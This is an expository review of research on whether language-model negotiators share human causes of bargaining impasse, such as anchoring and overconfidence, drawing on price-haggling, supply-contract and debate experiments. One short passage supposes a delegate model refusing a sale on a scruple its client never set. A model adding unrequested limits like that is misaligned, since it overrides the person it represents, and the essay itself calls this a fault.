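# Whether language-model negotiators inherit human causes of bargaining impasse

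## Impasse and the ways a model could share its human causes

A bargaining impasse is a negotiation that ends without a deal although some deal would have left every party better off. Suppose a shop has promised a woman $40 for her bicycle, so she should accept no less from anyone else. A potential buyer can get a similar bicycle elsewhere for $60, so he should pay no more than that. These figures are the parties' reservation values, the worst terms each should accept given what each gets if talks fail. The range between them, from $40 to $60, is the bargaining zone, the terms that both prefer to no deal. At $50, each gains $10. If they part without a sale, they miss out on a combined gain of $20.

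People often reach an impasse when they bargain, and psychologists and economists trace many of these failures to a few biases. Language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing, now negotiate too, sometimes for a buyer or seller and sometimes as stand-ins for people in simulations. They may have learned the same biases from that writing.

*Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022), a review of management research, uses the word impasse more broadly, to include talks that one or both sides break off because they prefer no deal. In its survey of people about their latest negotiation that ended without agreement, respondents said that both sides wanted the impasse in 17% of cases, one side forced it on the other in 39%, and neither side wanted it in 44%. The narrower sense excludes a seller who rightly walks away from a bad price, because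 she has made no mistake that needs explaining.

### Why talks end without a deal

Sometimes there is no bargaining zone. If the shop had offered the seller $60 and the buyer's alternative had cost $40, no price would have suited both. Walking away is then the correct result, because any agreement would leave at least one of them worse off.

Talks can also fail between two perfectly rational people who have a zone of possible agreement, because neither knows the other's reservation value. The buyer who would pay $60 has a reason to talk as if he would pay less, and the seller who would accept $40 has a reason to ask for more. Each risks losing the sale to get a better price. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied traders who each know their own value but only the range from which the other's comes. They proved that if the two ranges overlap,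 either trader may refuse to take part and no outsider adds money, then no bargaining rules lead rational traders to a sale in every case where the buyer values the object more.

The size of the loss depends on the ranges. Suppose each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that even under the best possible rules, the object changes hands only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. In one game that reaches this limit, both traders name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, the sale takes place at the midpoint. In equilibrium, where neither trader can gain by changing strategy alone, the seller names two thirds of her value plus $25, and the buyer names two thirds of his plus $8.33. The bicycle seller therefore asks $51.67 and her buyer bids $48.33. Both prices lie inside the zone, but there is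 no sale because her ask exceeds his bid. It follows that about 44% of the pairs that have a zone fail to trade, though these are the pairs with the least to gain, and the traders still realise about 84% of the total value on offer.

This limit does not apply when both sides know both reservation values. Nor does it apply when every possible buyer values the object more than every possible seller does, because a fixed price in between then suits everyone. It also applies only to traders who shade their offers to maximize their expected gain. Two traders who announced their true values and split the difference would trade whenever a deal could benefit both. A language model that is too frank or too compliant could therefore close more deals than perfectly rational bargainers would, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence of skill.

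In the remaining kind of impasse, the wasted zone, a bias or mistake loses a deal that was within reach and that private information did not block. In a clear human example from *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), business students arguing a mock lawsuit failed to settle 35% of the time, but only 4% if they had first listed the weaknesses of their own case. Legal fees rose with every round of delay, so each pair always had something to save by settling.

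Most experiments report a deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, which mixes up all three kinds of failure. Suppose 65 of 100 negotiations have a bargaining zone. An ideal pair would agree 65 times, but so would a pair that missed 13 good deals and struck 13 loss-making ones. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) avoids the worst of this problem by reporting negotiations with and without a zone separately. Five models from 2025, all since superseded, haggled over Craigslist and Amazon goods in 15,000 negotiations, a third of them without a zone. Where a zone existed, the models' average deal rates ran from 86% to 98%. Where none existed, some models in the seller's role still agreed to sell at a loss. GPT-4.1 did so in 2.3% of such negotiations on average, and in 11.5% when OpenAI's o3 was the buyer.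 Even these separate figures don't show how many of the missed deals were avoidable, because that would require an estimate of what perfectly rational traders would have achieved with the same goods.

Schweinsberg and colleagues cite an analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations in which 55% ended without a deal, but that figure includes buyers who never valued the item enough for a deal to be possible. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (2025) estimates that, for the median product, 37% of negotiations fail even when the buyer values the good more than the seller does. That is still an upper limit on what bias could explain, because some of those failures come from buyers and sellers rationally concealing how much they value the good.

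### Five human causes

Researchers have most studied five causes of impasse in negotiations where a deal would have benefited both sides. Anchoring is the pull of a first number on later estimates and offers, so a seller who opened at $90 may see $65 as a generous concession. Overconfidence means rating one's chance of winning higher than the evidence supports, as when a plaintiff turns down a settlement worth more than the trial will probably bring. A self-serving fairness judgment is a sincere belief that the fair outcome is the one that favours one's own side. The bicycle seller then holds out for $55 while her buyer stops at $45, each believing their own price is fair. Reactive devaluation is rating a proposal lower because the opposing side made it, so a buyer who would find $50 reasonable if a friend suggested it is suspicious when the seller does. A sacred value is one that its holder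 refuses to trade for money or other ordinary goods, as the seller might if the bicycle had belonged to her dead brother.

The last of these, refusal to trade a sacred value, does not fit easily with the definition of impasse. If no sum would compensate the seller, there is no zone of possible agreement on price, so Schweinsberg and colleagues expect both sides to prefer failure in such disputes. They also report that symbolic concessions can work where cash offers give offence. The refusal therefore produces an impasse in the strict sense only if other terms, perhaps an apology or an acknowledgement, would have left both sides better off in their own judgment.

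Schweinsberg and colleagues describe fairness judgments as raising a negotiator's reservation price until the zone of possible agreement shrinks or vanishes. It is safer to say that these judgments move the limit the negotiator feels, because the negotiator's alternative hasn't changed. The shop still offers $40, so a seller who refuses $50 still loses $10.

Experimenters usually state a model's reservation value in its instructions. This makes the zone of possible agreement exact, which is a great advantage over field data, but it also rules out some of the causes under test. Overconfidence leads litigants to misjudge what a trial would bring, but a model that is given the figure has nothing to estimate. Bergemann and colleagues also require each model to calculate its gain before it decides on an offer. Anchoring could still shift offers in such a set-up, and distrust could still delay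 acceptance, but a test for overconfidence would have to have the model estimate its own prospects.

The width of the bargaining zone also affects whether bias leads to impasse. Schweinsberg and colleagues note that the zones in popular classroom exercises range from 72% to 100%, compared with about 5% in studies of car purchases. In zones as wide as those in the exercises, two badly biased negotiators can still agree on a price that suits both. A model could therefore show a clear bias in its offers and never lose a deal because of it.

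### Five routes into a model

If a model does show one of these biases, the cause need not be the human one. The usual explanation for self-serving judgment in people is motivated reasoning. For example, a seller who wants more money weighs the evidence to reach the conclusion she wants. A model could do the same only if it had its own stake in the outcome, beyond that of the party it represents. Its bias should then grow with that stake and disappear when it judges a dispute between strangers. Such a stake is hard to create. If an experimenter tells a model that it will receive $100, the model may write what a person with $100 at stake would write without having any interest in the money, so a bias that grows with the stated stake could come from either imitation or motive.

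A second possibility is a limit in processing. A model may lose track of who conceded what, or fail at arithmetic across several issues at once. Such errors should become more common as talks get longer and more complicated, become less common when the model has an aid such as a notebook or calculator, and favour neither side. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) reports a result that roughly fits this pattern. Five agents bargained over a regulation for up to fifteen turns, after which an authority decided whatever was still open. Without structured notes, 314 of 315 runs ended with no agreement. When the agents kept their own short notes on concessions and open issues, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement.

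A simple lack of capacity does not explain all the experiment's results. More room to write made no difference, and neither did free-form private thinking, the built-in reasoning modes of three model families or a ready-made summary of the talks. Andric suggests, as an interpretation, that writing the notes helps agents recognise when a deal is close. The scenarios also have no numerical payoffs, so nobody can calculate a bargaining zone, and holding out for the authority's decision may have been sensible for some parties. However, a hand-written program that conceded more as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs, so deals were at least possible under the same rules.

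Models may also simply copy people. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, most of it written by people. If people in those texts scoff at the other side's offers, a model that continues such a text will scoff too. A copied pattern should be present before any later training, and it should appear even when the model has no stake in the outcome, as readily in a story about strangers as in its own negotiation. It should also have the same direction as the human bias. But textbooks that describe anchoring also warn against it, so copying could produce the bias in an ordinary haggling scene and the textbook correction in a scene that resembles a famous experiment. This is a reason to distrust tests that reuse an experiment's original wording.

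Post-training, the later training on instructions, human ratings or rewards that shapes a model into an assistant, may add habits of its own. Agreeableness is the obvious candidate, and it would make impasse less likely because an agreeable negotiator accepts too much. Bergemann and colleagues blame the bad deals in their tournament on pretraining, which they say rewards fluency and agreeableness, but the tournament does not test that explanation. They do show that later training easily changes the deal rate. They trained two small open models, versions of Qwen3, on transcripts of another model bargaining with itself. The small models then captured roughly twice the share of the gains, but their deal rate fell. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for each outcome, brought the deal rate back up but reversed part of the increase in share. The scores did not distinguish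 a sensible refusal from a foolish acceptance, so the models learned to close deals. If a habit comes from post-training, the model should lack it before that stage, and a different pretrained model should acquire it when trained on the same data.

The simplest way a model could share a human cause of impasse is through the role prompt, the instruction that tells it which side it represents and what it wants. A bias that comes from the prompt's wording should disappear when that wording is removed. The prompt that Bergemann and colleagues used advises models to anchor with aggressive opening offers, so sellers' high opening offers are weak evidence of the models' own tendencies. Differences between the models are better evidence, because all five received the same advice. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its reservation value, while the other four opened at about twice theirs.

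People respond to instructions as well. Schweinsberg and colleagues describe a study in which 29% of negotiations ended without a deal. In a second study, identical except for an added sentence telling participants to aim for an agreement, 1.15% ended without one.

A prompt can also trigger a pattern copied from the training text without describing it. The words "you represent the plaintiff" contain no advice to be overconfident, but they may lead the model to talk as plaintiffs do in that text. Removing the role would then remove the bias, even though the bias came from pretraining. To separate this effect from that of explicit advice, an experimenter has to remove the tactical advice first and then the role, checking after each step whether the bias remains.

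### Delegates and imitators

Whether a bias is a fault depends on the model's job. The prompt in the Bergemann experiments has the model bargain "on behalf of" someone. If it turns down $50 for the bicycle because the offer came from the other side, its client is $10 worse off and the model has done its job badly. But a researcher who asks a model to imitate a human seller wants it to reproduce human biases. If people turn down such an offer one time in five, a model that always accepts it is inaccurate.

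Andric calls the two roles solver and sampler. A solver looks for the best move, while a sampler should reproduce the spread of what people do, including late concessions and failed talks. Andric therefore rejects simulations in which every negotiation fails or nearly every one ends in compromise, since no record of human bargaining looks like either. The agents with notebooks fail as samplers on this test, despite their agreements.

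The jobs are harder to tell apart when the client holds the value in question. A delegate that refuses to sell the dead brother's bicycle at any price is acting correctly if its client told it to refuse, but is at fault if the client asked only for the best price and the model added that scruple itself.

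## Anchoring in price negotiations between models

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described an experiment with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. People watched it stop, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. In bargaining, the first offer can have a similar effect. Bergemann and colleagues cite Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), who showed that an opening offer shifts the other side's reference point and predicts the final price.

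An opening offer, unlike a random number, may carry information. A seller who asks $90 for a bicycle probably has a higher minimum price than one who asks $60, so a buyer who expects to pay more after hearing $90 may be reasoning well. A higher final price after a higher opening offer is therefore weak evidence of bias in both models and people.

### Instructing the seller to open high

*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of anchoring in models. One model sold and another, usually a copy of it, bought items from a dataset of Craigslist haggling, which supplied a target price for each side. With 161 items and two dialogues per item, each condition had 322 dialogues of up to 20 turns. In the baseline, neither side received tactical advice. In the second condition, the researchers explained the anchoring effect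 to the seller and told it to open above its target. In the third, they also warned the buyer and advised it to keep its own target in mind, make a low counter-offer and ask the seller to justify the price.

The results are scores on a scale built from the two target prices. To make them easier to read, the table converts the average scores into prices for an imaginary item that the buyer hopes to get for $100 and the seller hopes to sell for $200. The models o1 and QwQ are reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they reply.

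| Buyer | Seller | No advice | Seller anchors | Seller anchors, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | $173 | $199 | $194 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | $156 | $194 | $185 |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3 | $141 | $185 | $171 |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 | $169 | $197 | $183 |
| o1 | GPT-4o | $155 | $183 | $169 |
| QwQ | Qwen2.5 | $150 | $167 | $149 |

When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the instruction to anchor raised the price by $26 to $44. The GPT-4o seller got almost exactly its target.

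One pair of dialogues suggests that the instruction may have changed more than the seller's opening price. Two copies of GPT-4o negotiated the rent on an apartment, with a target of $2,550 for the seller and $1,530 for the buyer. In the baseline, the seller opened at $2,550 and they settled at $2,150. With the instruction, the seller opened at $2,750 and they settled at $2,450. The buyer's first two bids were $1,530 and $1,900 both times. The opening rose by $200 but the final rent rose by $300, which is more than a pull towards the opening would explain. With the instruction, the seller's first concession also shrank from $250 to $100, and the seller hinted that utilities might be included. Other sellers may also have conceded less when given the instruction, in which case the table overstates the effect of the opening price.

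The warned condition gives better evidence of bias, because a buyer who knows that the seller will open above its real target has no reason to treat the high price as information. If the unwarned buyers had only been making sensible inferences from the seller's price, the warning should have brought prices most of the way back to the baseline. For GPT-4o, it removed only about $5 of the $26 increase. Takenami and colleagues note that people who know about anchoring are also still affected by it.

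Buyers who paid more were about as satisfied. After each negotiation, both agents answered a 16-question survey designed for human negotiators, on a scale from 1 to 7. As a buyer, GPT-4o's average satisfaction with the outcome was 4.96 in the baseline and 5.00 after an anchored negotiation. In 32 of the 50 pairs of dialogues that the researchers read closely, the buyer was more satisfied after the anchored one. The researchers suggest that the buyer sees the seller's retreat from a high opening as its own success. The apartment dialogues don't fit this very well, because the seller came down by $400 in the baseline and only $300 in the anchored version, yet the buyer rated the anchored negotiation more highly. The survey is also not very reliable, since some average scores rose by a full point when the researchers gave the models the finished transcripts and asked again.

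The results only partly support the paper's summary, which describes reasoning models as less prone to anchoring. Without a warning, o1 lost $28 to the anchor and GPT-4o lost $26. o1 did clearly better only after the warning, losing $14 while GPT-4o lost $21. The warning came with three pieces of advice, so o1 may have been better at following advice rather than less prone to anchoring. It also paid less than GPT-4o in the baseline, where there was no anchor to resist. The results for QwQ support the summary more strongly. Without a warning, QwQ lost $17, while Qwen2.5, the model its developers built it from, lost $28. With a warning, QwQ lost nothing.

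Takenami and colleagues also gave each agent a random personality. They found no significant correlation between a buyer's traits, including agreeableness, and how far the anchor moved it, which is some evidence against the idea that anchored models are simply being polite. They suspect that the models absorbed the bias from human text, but they did not test this.

### How an opening price reaches the final price

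An opening offer can raise the final price even if neither side's judgment of the item changes. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform on which models play bargaining games. In one game, GPT-4 sold an object to another copy of GPT-4. The researchers drew the seller's cost at random between 20 and 40 units of a made-up currency and the buyer's value between 60 and 80. Over 100 games, the first and final prices had a rank correlation of 0.716, where 1 would mean that both prices ranked the games in the same order.

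Some of this correlation between opening and final prices would exist without anchoring, even between perfectly rational traders. A seller whose cost is 40 has good reason to ask for more, and to settle for more, than a seller whose cost is 20.

Bianchi and colleagues also found a pattern that would strengthen the link between opening and final prices. Each new offer tended to be close to the average of the previous two, as if both sides were splitting the difference. Suppose that the bicycle seller, whose limit is $40, and her buyer, whose limit is $60, follow this rule exactly. She asks $90 and he bids $30. The next offers are $60 from her, $45 from him, $52.50 from her and $48.75 from him, and they approach $50. If she had asked $75 and he had still bid $30, the offers would have approached $45. Under this rule, the price tends towards one third of the opening price plus two thirds of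 the first bid, so if his first bid stays the same, every extra $3 on her opening price earns her $1. If he accepts her first midpoint offer, every extra $3 earns her $1.50.

The buyer in this example values the bicycle correctly but loses money because he treats the midpoint as fair, and the seller chooses one end of the range. He would benefit from an instruction to open lower, but not from one to ignore the first price when estimating the bicycle's value.

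Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-4 play a buyer who valued the item at ten times the seller's cost, so almost any price the seller named would have been a bargain. The buyer still bid above the seller's price in 41% of games, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. Telling it to be self-interested made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 treated meeting in the middle as necessary for success.

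Models can also misjudge the value itself. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make numerical guesses about everyday matters such as the weather and share prices. Each question included a factual hint, and two of its three versions added a low or a high number, for example a prediction of 60°F or 76°F. The guesses differed in the direction of the numbers in all but 11 of 162 comparisons. Asking the models to reason step by step or to ignore the hint did not eliminate the effect. Some of the numbers, including last week's highest and lowest share price, were relevant evidence, so shifting towards them was partly reasonable.

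Varying only the opening price is a cleaner test of anchoring than correlating prices across different games. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) did this in AgoraBench, their set of simulated markets, where the seller of a camera opened at $550 in one market and $520 in the other.

| Buyer | Average price, seller opens at $550 | Average price, seller opens at $520 | Average price, buyer opens |
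|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

With the extra $30, the two Pro models paid $12.50 and $14.80 more, close to the $15 that splitting the difference once would produce. Gemini 1.5 Flash paid $5.40 more. All three models are now old, and three averages without a margin of error cannot establish the size of the effect, but every buyer paid more.

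Making the first offer helped the two Pro models but not Gemini 1.5 Flash, which paid the most when it opened. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) claims that the side that opens generally has an advantage, and attributes most of the variation in final prices to the opening offer. NegotiationArena provides a counterexample in another version of its game, where the item cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. The seller always opened, yet most pairs of models settled below the midpoint of 50, and GPT-4 paid 41 on average as the buyer. Opening helps only if the first offer is ambitious and the other side doesn't push back harder.

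*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a study of supply contracts, shows most clearly the danger of reading too much into correlations. A buyer who would resell goods at $60 each bargained over a quantity and a total payment with a seller who could make them for $30 each. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each played both sides, in 2,160 negotiations of up to ten rounds.

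When the buyer opened, the correlation between the first and the final quantity was 0.911, but this mostly reflects demand rather than anchoring. Buyers with high demand opened at 77.8 units on average and those with low demand at 41.6, and their final quantities differed accordingly. Among high-demand buyers alone the correlation was 0.349, and among low-demand buyers 0.310. When the seller opened, it had no access to the buyer's demand and proposed about 60 units to everyone, so its openings predicted the final quantity poorly, with a correlation of 0.164.

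The total payment was more closely correlated with the opening, with coefficients from 0.478 to 0.725 when demand was held constant. Even these correlations cannot be attributed to anchoring, because they pool nine models and four settings of the parties' patience. Liang and Xu told the agents how much each round of delay would reduce each side's profit, and these patience settings had by far the largest effect on how the two sides divided the gains. A more patient party will probably both open higher and settle higher. Showing anchoring would have required imposing different openings on otherwise identical negotiations.

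### Whether an anchor breaks a deal

In the supply-contract study, haggling delayed deals far more often than it prevented them. The pairs reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations but took 2.98 rounds on average, while perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. In one sample transcript, two copies of Gemini 3 Pro took two rounds to agree on a contract that should in theory have taken one. After accounting for losses from delay, the pairs kept 66% of the possible gain, compared with 96% in the theoretical benchmark. Liang and Xu attribute some of the delay to opening moves. Sellers who proposed 60 units to every buyer could not reach the right quantity at once, and buyers who had named the right quantity still haggled over the payment. Anchoring bias may have contributed little to either problem.

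The experiments by Takenami and colleagues provide almost no evidence about impasse, because the buyers had little reason to leave the negotiation. The researchers wanted enough completed sales to analyse, so they told every buyer that it could pay more than its target if the item was really good or came with perks, and they set no upper limit.

Bergemann and colleagues, whose tournament allowed ten rounds, gave their models firm limits. The model with the highest deal rate also captured the largest share of the gains. It opened far above its cost and then conceded step by step. A cautious model that conceded quickly had both the smallest share and the lowest deal rate as a buyer. The low deal rate is odd, because a buyer who concedes quickly ought to be easy to agree with. The tournament cannot explain it, because the five models differ in many ways besides their openings, but it does show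 that ambitious openings and a high deal rate are compatible.

The openings in that tournament were also less extreme than they sound. For the Craigslist items, Bergemann and colleagues set the seller's reservation value at 30% to 45% of the posted price. The most aggressive average opening in the tournament, three times the reservation value, was therefore on average only about 12% above the posted price, and an opening of twice the reservation value was about 25% below it. Both sides could look up the item's past price range. A buyer who sees that an item usually sells for between $50 and $100 is unlikely to be shocked or badly anchored by a price of $112.

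A high opening causes an impasse only if the seller comes down too slowly for the time available. Suppose the bicycle seller opens at P dollars, cuts her price by c dollars each time, and can name n prices before the talks end. Her last price is P − (n − 1)c, and the buyer can accept it only if it is at most his limit of $60. With an opening of $90, cuts of $8 and five prices, she finishes at $58, and he buys. With an opening of $120, she finishes at $88. If the buyer has raised his bid from $20 in steps of $4, his last bid is $36, below her limit of $40, and the talks end in an impasse. With nine prices instead of five, she would have reached $56, which he could accept. If both sides had instead split the difference, starting from the same $120 opening and $20 bid, she would have moved to $70 and he to $45, which she could accept.

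The habit of splitting the difference, which makes models easy to exploit, thus also protects them from impasse. A high opening offer risks impasse when a negotiator concedes by small fixed amounts, especially when the deadline is short or the zone of possible agreement is narrow. Bergemann and colleagues found that the weaker models performed well only on items with a wide zone.

In one AgoraBench test, slow concessions probably did prevent deals, though the buyer was the one opening aggressively. Oh and colleagues tested a method in which a fixed schedule sets the buyer's bids, starting at half its budget and rising evenly to the full amount. Six models used the method to buy a single product from a DeepSeek seller. On average they reached a deal in 36.2% of negotiations, compared with 96.4% when they chose their own bids. Oh and colleagues blame the rigidity of the schedule. Patient sellers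 dragged the talks out until they failed, and impatient ones left.

The low opening alone cannot explain the failures. All six models followed the same schedule, yet the deal rate was 76.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.9% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The models' messages while bidding, or their choice of when to stop, must also have mattered. The comparison changes both the opening and the later concessions, so it cannot separate their effects.

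*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* reports that, beyond a moderate length, the chance of agreement fell with each further turn, and suggests fatigue or entrenchment as possible causes. A simpler explanation is that easy deals close early. The negotiations still running after many turns would then mostly be those with a narrow bargaining zone or none, and they would fail more often however patient the agents were.

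An extreme opening could also end the talks by misleading the other side. A buyer whose limit is $60 may hear $120, conclude that no deal is possible and leave. That conclusion would often have been sensible in the tournament, where a third of the negotiations had no zone of possible agreement. The impasse would then come from a reasonable inference about a misleading price. Anchoring would make the buyer less likely to leave, because $120 would raise its idea of a normal price.

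Anchoring can make impasse more or less likely, depending on whose price the negotiator is anchored to. A buyer anchored to the seller's price concedes more, pays more and closes the deal, as the buyers did in the experiments of Takenami and colleagues. A seller anchored to her own opening price is more likely to prevent a deal. Having asked for $120, she may see an offer of $55 as an insult, although the shop would give her only $40. None of these experiments measured whether a model becomes attached to its own opening price in this way.

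A test would need to fix both reservation values, include narrow zones of possible agreement, and have a program set the seller's prices. The experimenter could then vary only the opening, using one and a half, three and six times the seller's limit, for example, while keeping later concessions the same and running both short and long deadlines. To separate anchoring from inference, the experimenter would tell some buyers that the opening came from a random draw, as on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel. A rational buyer would ignore such a number, so any effect on its bids or its readiness to leave would be anchoring. To test the seller's attachment to its own number, the program would make the model's first offer and then hand over the negotiation. If models given a $120 opening rejected $55 more often than those given $70, with the same limit and the same time left, anchoring would be preventing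 deals.

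## Overconfidence in debates between models

A seller who clings to her opening price misjudges the offer she receives. Negotiators can also misjudge what will happen if they refuse an offer. This is easy to do when a judge or arbitrator will decide the dispute, because each side has to predict the ruling before it knows what to accept, and people tend to predict in their own favour.

Final-offer arbitration gives a clean measure of overconfidence. When a union and an employer cannot agree on a wage, each submits a last offer and the arbitrator must pick one of the two, so exactly half of all final offers win. *The Role of Perspective-Taking Ability in Negotiating under Different Forms of Arbitration* (Neale and Bazerman, 1983) reports an experiment in which 80 pairs of students negotiated under this system or under conventional arbitration, where the arbitrator may award any figure. On average,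 negotiators put the chance that the arbitrator would pick their offer at 68%, according to *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Bazerman and Farber, 1987). Someone who expects to win two times in three has little reason to concede. In the laboratory experiments of *The Chilling Effect Of Optimism*, optimistic expectations left the two sides further apart in their final positions and made a dispute more likely.

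Korobkin, in *Psychological Impediments to Mediation Success*, attributes overconfidence to people's tendency to give more weight to facts that favour the outcome they want and to overrate their own abilities, especially when they feel in control of the result. In an injury claim he mediated, the only open question was whether the defendant had been negligent. The defendant's lawyer put his chance of winning at 90%, and the plaintiff's lawyer put his at 70%.

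### The settlement condition

Suppose a plaintiff sues for an award of J dollars, a trial would cost each side c dollars, and both sides care only about how much money they end up with on average. Let P be the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins, and D the defendant's estimate of the same thing. The plaintiff expects a trial to bring in P × J − c and will refuse any smaller settlement. The defendant expects a trial to cost D × J + c and will refuse to pay more. A settlement that both would accept exists only if the plaintiff's minimum is no higher than the defendant's maximum, which means that

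(P − D) × J ≤ 2c.

*Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* (Gans, 2024) gives a version of this condition that allows the parties' costs to differ. The left-hand side is the parties' disagreement about what the case is worth, and the right-hand side is what they jointly save by avoiding a trial. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) summarises an influential 1984 model by Priest and Klein, in which a dispute goes to trial when this disagreement exceeds the savings.

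The difference between the two estimates, not their size, affects whether the sides can settle. If both sides think the plaintiff has a 90% chance of winning, they can settle for a large sum, and if both think she has a 10% chance, they can settle for a small one. In Korobkin's case, the plaintiff's estimate was 70% and the defendant's was 10%, so a settlement would have required each side's trial costs to reach at least 30% of the award.

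This kind of failure is an impasse in the strict sense, because the parties would have a bargaining zone 2c wide if both knew the plaintiff's true chance of winning. Overconfidence, like a self-serving fairness judgment, changes only the parties' perceived limits.

Optimism does not explain every failure, however. Bazerman and Farber noted that unions and employers settle more often under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration. If optimism caused most of the failures, the bargaining zone for parties with identical expectations should be wider under final-offer arbitration, because a wider zone lets parties be more optimistic and still reach a deal. Bazerman and Farber calculated these zones and found that they were narrower. This suggests that something else was preventing deals too, although the test assumes that people are equally optimistic under both systems.

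### Both debaters expect to win

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports on 60 policy debates among ten models, all since superseded. After each of a debate's three rounds, both models privately bet between 0 and 100 on their own victory, and the researchers read the bet as a percentage chance.

Because exactly one side wins a debate, the researchers could detect overconfidence without knowing who deserved to win. If a strong model rightly gives itself an 80% chance of winning, its opponent should give itself 20%. The two estimates should add up to 100%, so the average estimate over many debates should be 50%.

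The models' average confidence that they would win was 72.9% after the opening round and 83.3% after the last. For comparison, Prasad and Nguyen give a figure of about 65% for human debaters. In 61.7% of the debates between models, both sides put their own chance of winning at 75% or more.

When a model debated a copy of itself, its average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the copies could see each other's bets, their confidence still rose by about ten points, from 63.5%. In another version, the researchers told the models that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, and their confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

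The rise in confidence is harder to justify than the high starting point, which may only reflect that the models haven't yet seen each other's arguments. By the end, both have read the same speeches. Anything in those speeches that makes one side more likely to win makes the other less likely to win, so one model may reasonably become more confident, but not both.

The debates do not show why this happens. The model may be playing its role, since debaters in the texts it learned from talk confidently. It may also give its own arguments more weight because it has just produced them. The result with stated odds fits either explanation. The opening figure of 50.0% shows little about the model's judgment, because a model can easily repeat a number it has been given. Its confidence later rose even though it had started at the correct figure.

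Prasad and Nguyen also tried a prompt that made the models look for weaknesses in their own case. With it, their confidence rose by only 3 points. Listing weaknesses also helped the students in the mock lawsuit, but that experiment measured settlements, while the debates measured only confidence.

### The debate figures in a lawsuit

The settlement condition converts these percentages into money. Suppose the award is $100,000, a trial would cost each side $10,000, and each party is as confident of winning as the average debater. The plaintiff's estimate P is then the average debater's confidence, and the defendant's estimate D is 100% minus that. The table rounds amounts to the nearest $1,000.

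| Debate | Each side's estimate of its own chance | Plaintiff wants at least | Defendant offers at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies told that the odds are even, first round | 50.0% | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Copies told that the odds are even, last round | 57.1% | $47,000 | $53,000 |
| Copies, first round | 64.1% | $54,000 | $46,000 |
| Different models, first round | 72.9% | $63,000 | $37,000 |
| Copies, last round | 75.2% | $65,000 | $35,000 |
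| Different models, last round | 83.3% | $73,000 | $27,000 |

If each side thinks it has a 73% chance of winning, the plaintiff wants at least $63,000 and the defendant offers at most $37,000, so they go to court. If each thinks it has a 57% chance, they can still settle for anything between $47,000 and $53,000. If the true chance is 50%, going to court leaves each side $10,000 worse off on average than settling for $50,000.

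This example is only an illustration, because none of the models negotiated a settlement and the result depends heavily on the assumed costs. When both sides are equally confident, they can settle only if their confidence exceeds 50% by no more than c/J. With these figures, the limit is 60%. If a trial cost each side $25,000, the limit would be 75%, and two parties who each gave themselves a 73% chance of winning would still have a narrow range in which to settle. Even when average confidence is 57%, some pairs may be well above 60% and therefore unable to settle.

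If only one side is overconfident, that side can benefit. Suppose the plaintiff's true chance of winning is 50%, she believes it is 65%, and the defendant judges it correctly. They can settle for between $55,000 and $60,000, more than the $50,000 that two realistic parties would probably agree on. The plaintiff's gain disappears once her estimate passes 70%, because she then demands more than the defendant will pay. *Overconfidence in Negotiation Revisited* (1997) similarly argues that overconfidence may sometimes benefit a buyer or seller.

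### What a debate leaves out

A debate has a winner and a loser, and the two sides can gain nothing together. A trial has the same structure, but a settlement saves both sides the costs of the trial. The debates are therefore evidence only about the prediction each party brings to settlement talks, not about whether a model would moderate its claims if it could gain from agreement.

It is also unclear whether the bets are predictions. Under the betting rule that Prasad and Nguyen describe in an appendix, the winner takes both bets, so a model gains its opponent's bet if it wins and forfeits its own if it loses. Raising its own bet can only increase its losses, so a model that wanted to maximise its winnings would bet zero however strong its case was. The models clearly didn't reason this way. They probably treated the bet as a rating of their confidence, but a rating of 73 need not mean that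 the model expects to win 73 times in 100.

A model's stated confidence may not influence its offers either. A person who turns down $50,000 because she believes she has a 73% chance in court is acting on her belief, but a model could write "73%" and then accept $50,000 because it is halfway between the two opening offers. Prasad and Nguyen measured only stated confidence. A model that splits the difference, as GPT-4 tended to in NegotiationArena, might settle cases that, by its own estimates, it should take to trial.

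A debater's success depends on its own speeches, so when it estimates its chance of winning, it is partly judging its own skill. A party to a lawsuit instead has to predict how a judge will read existing facts. If models mainly overrate their own performance, they might predict verdicts fairly well, even when they represent one side.

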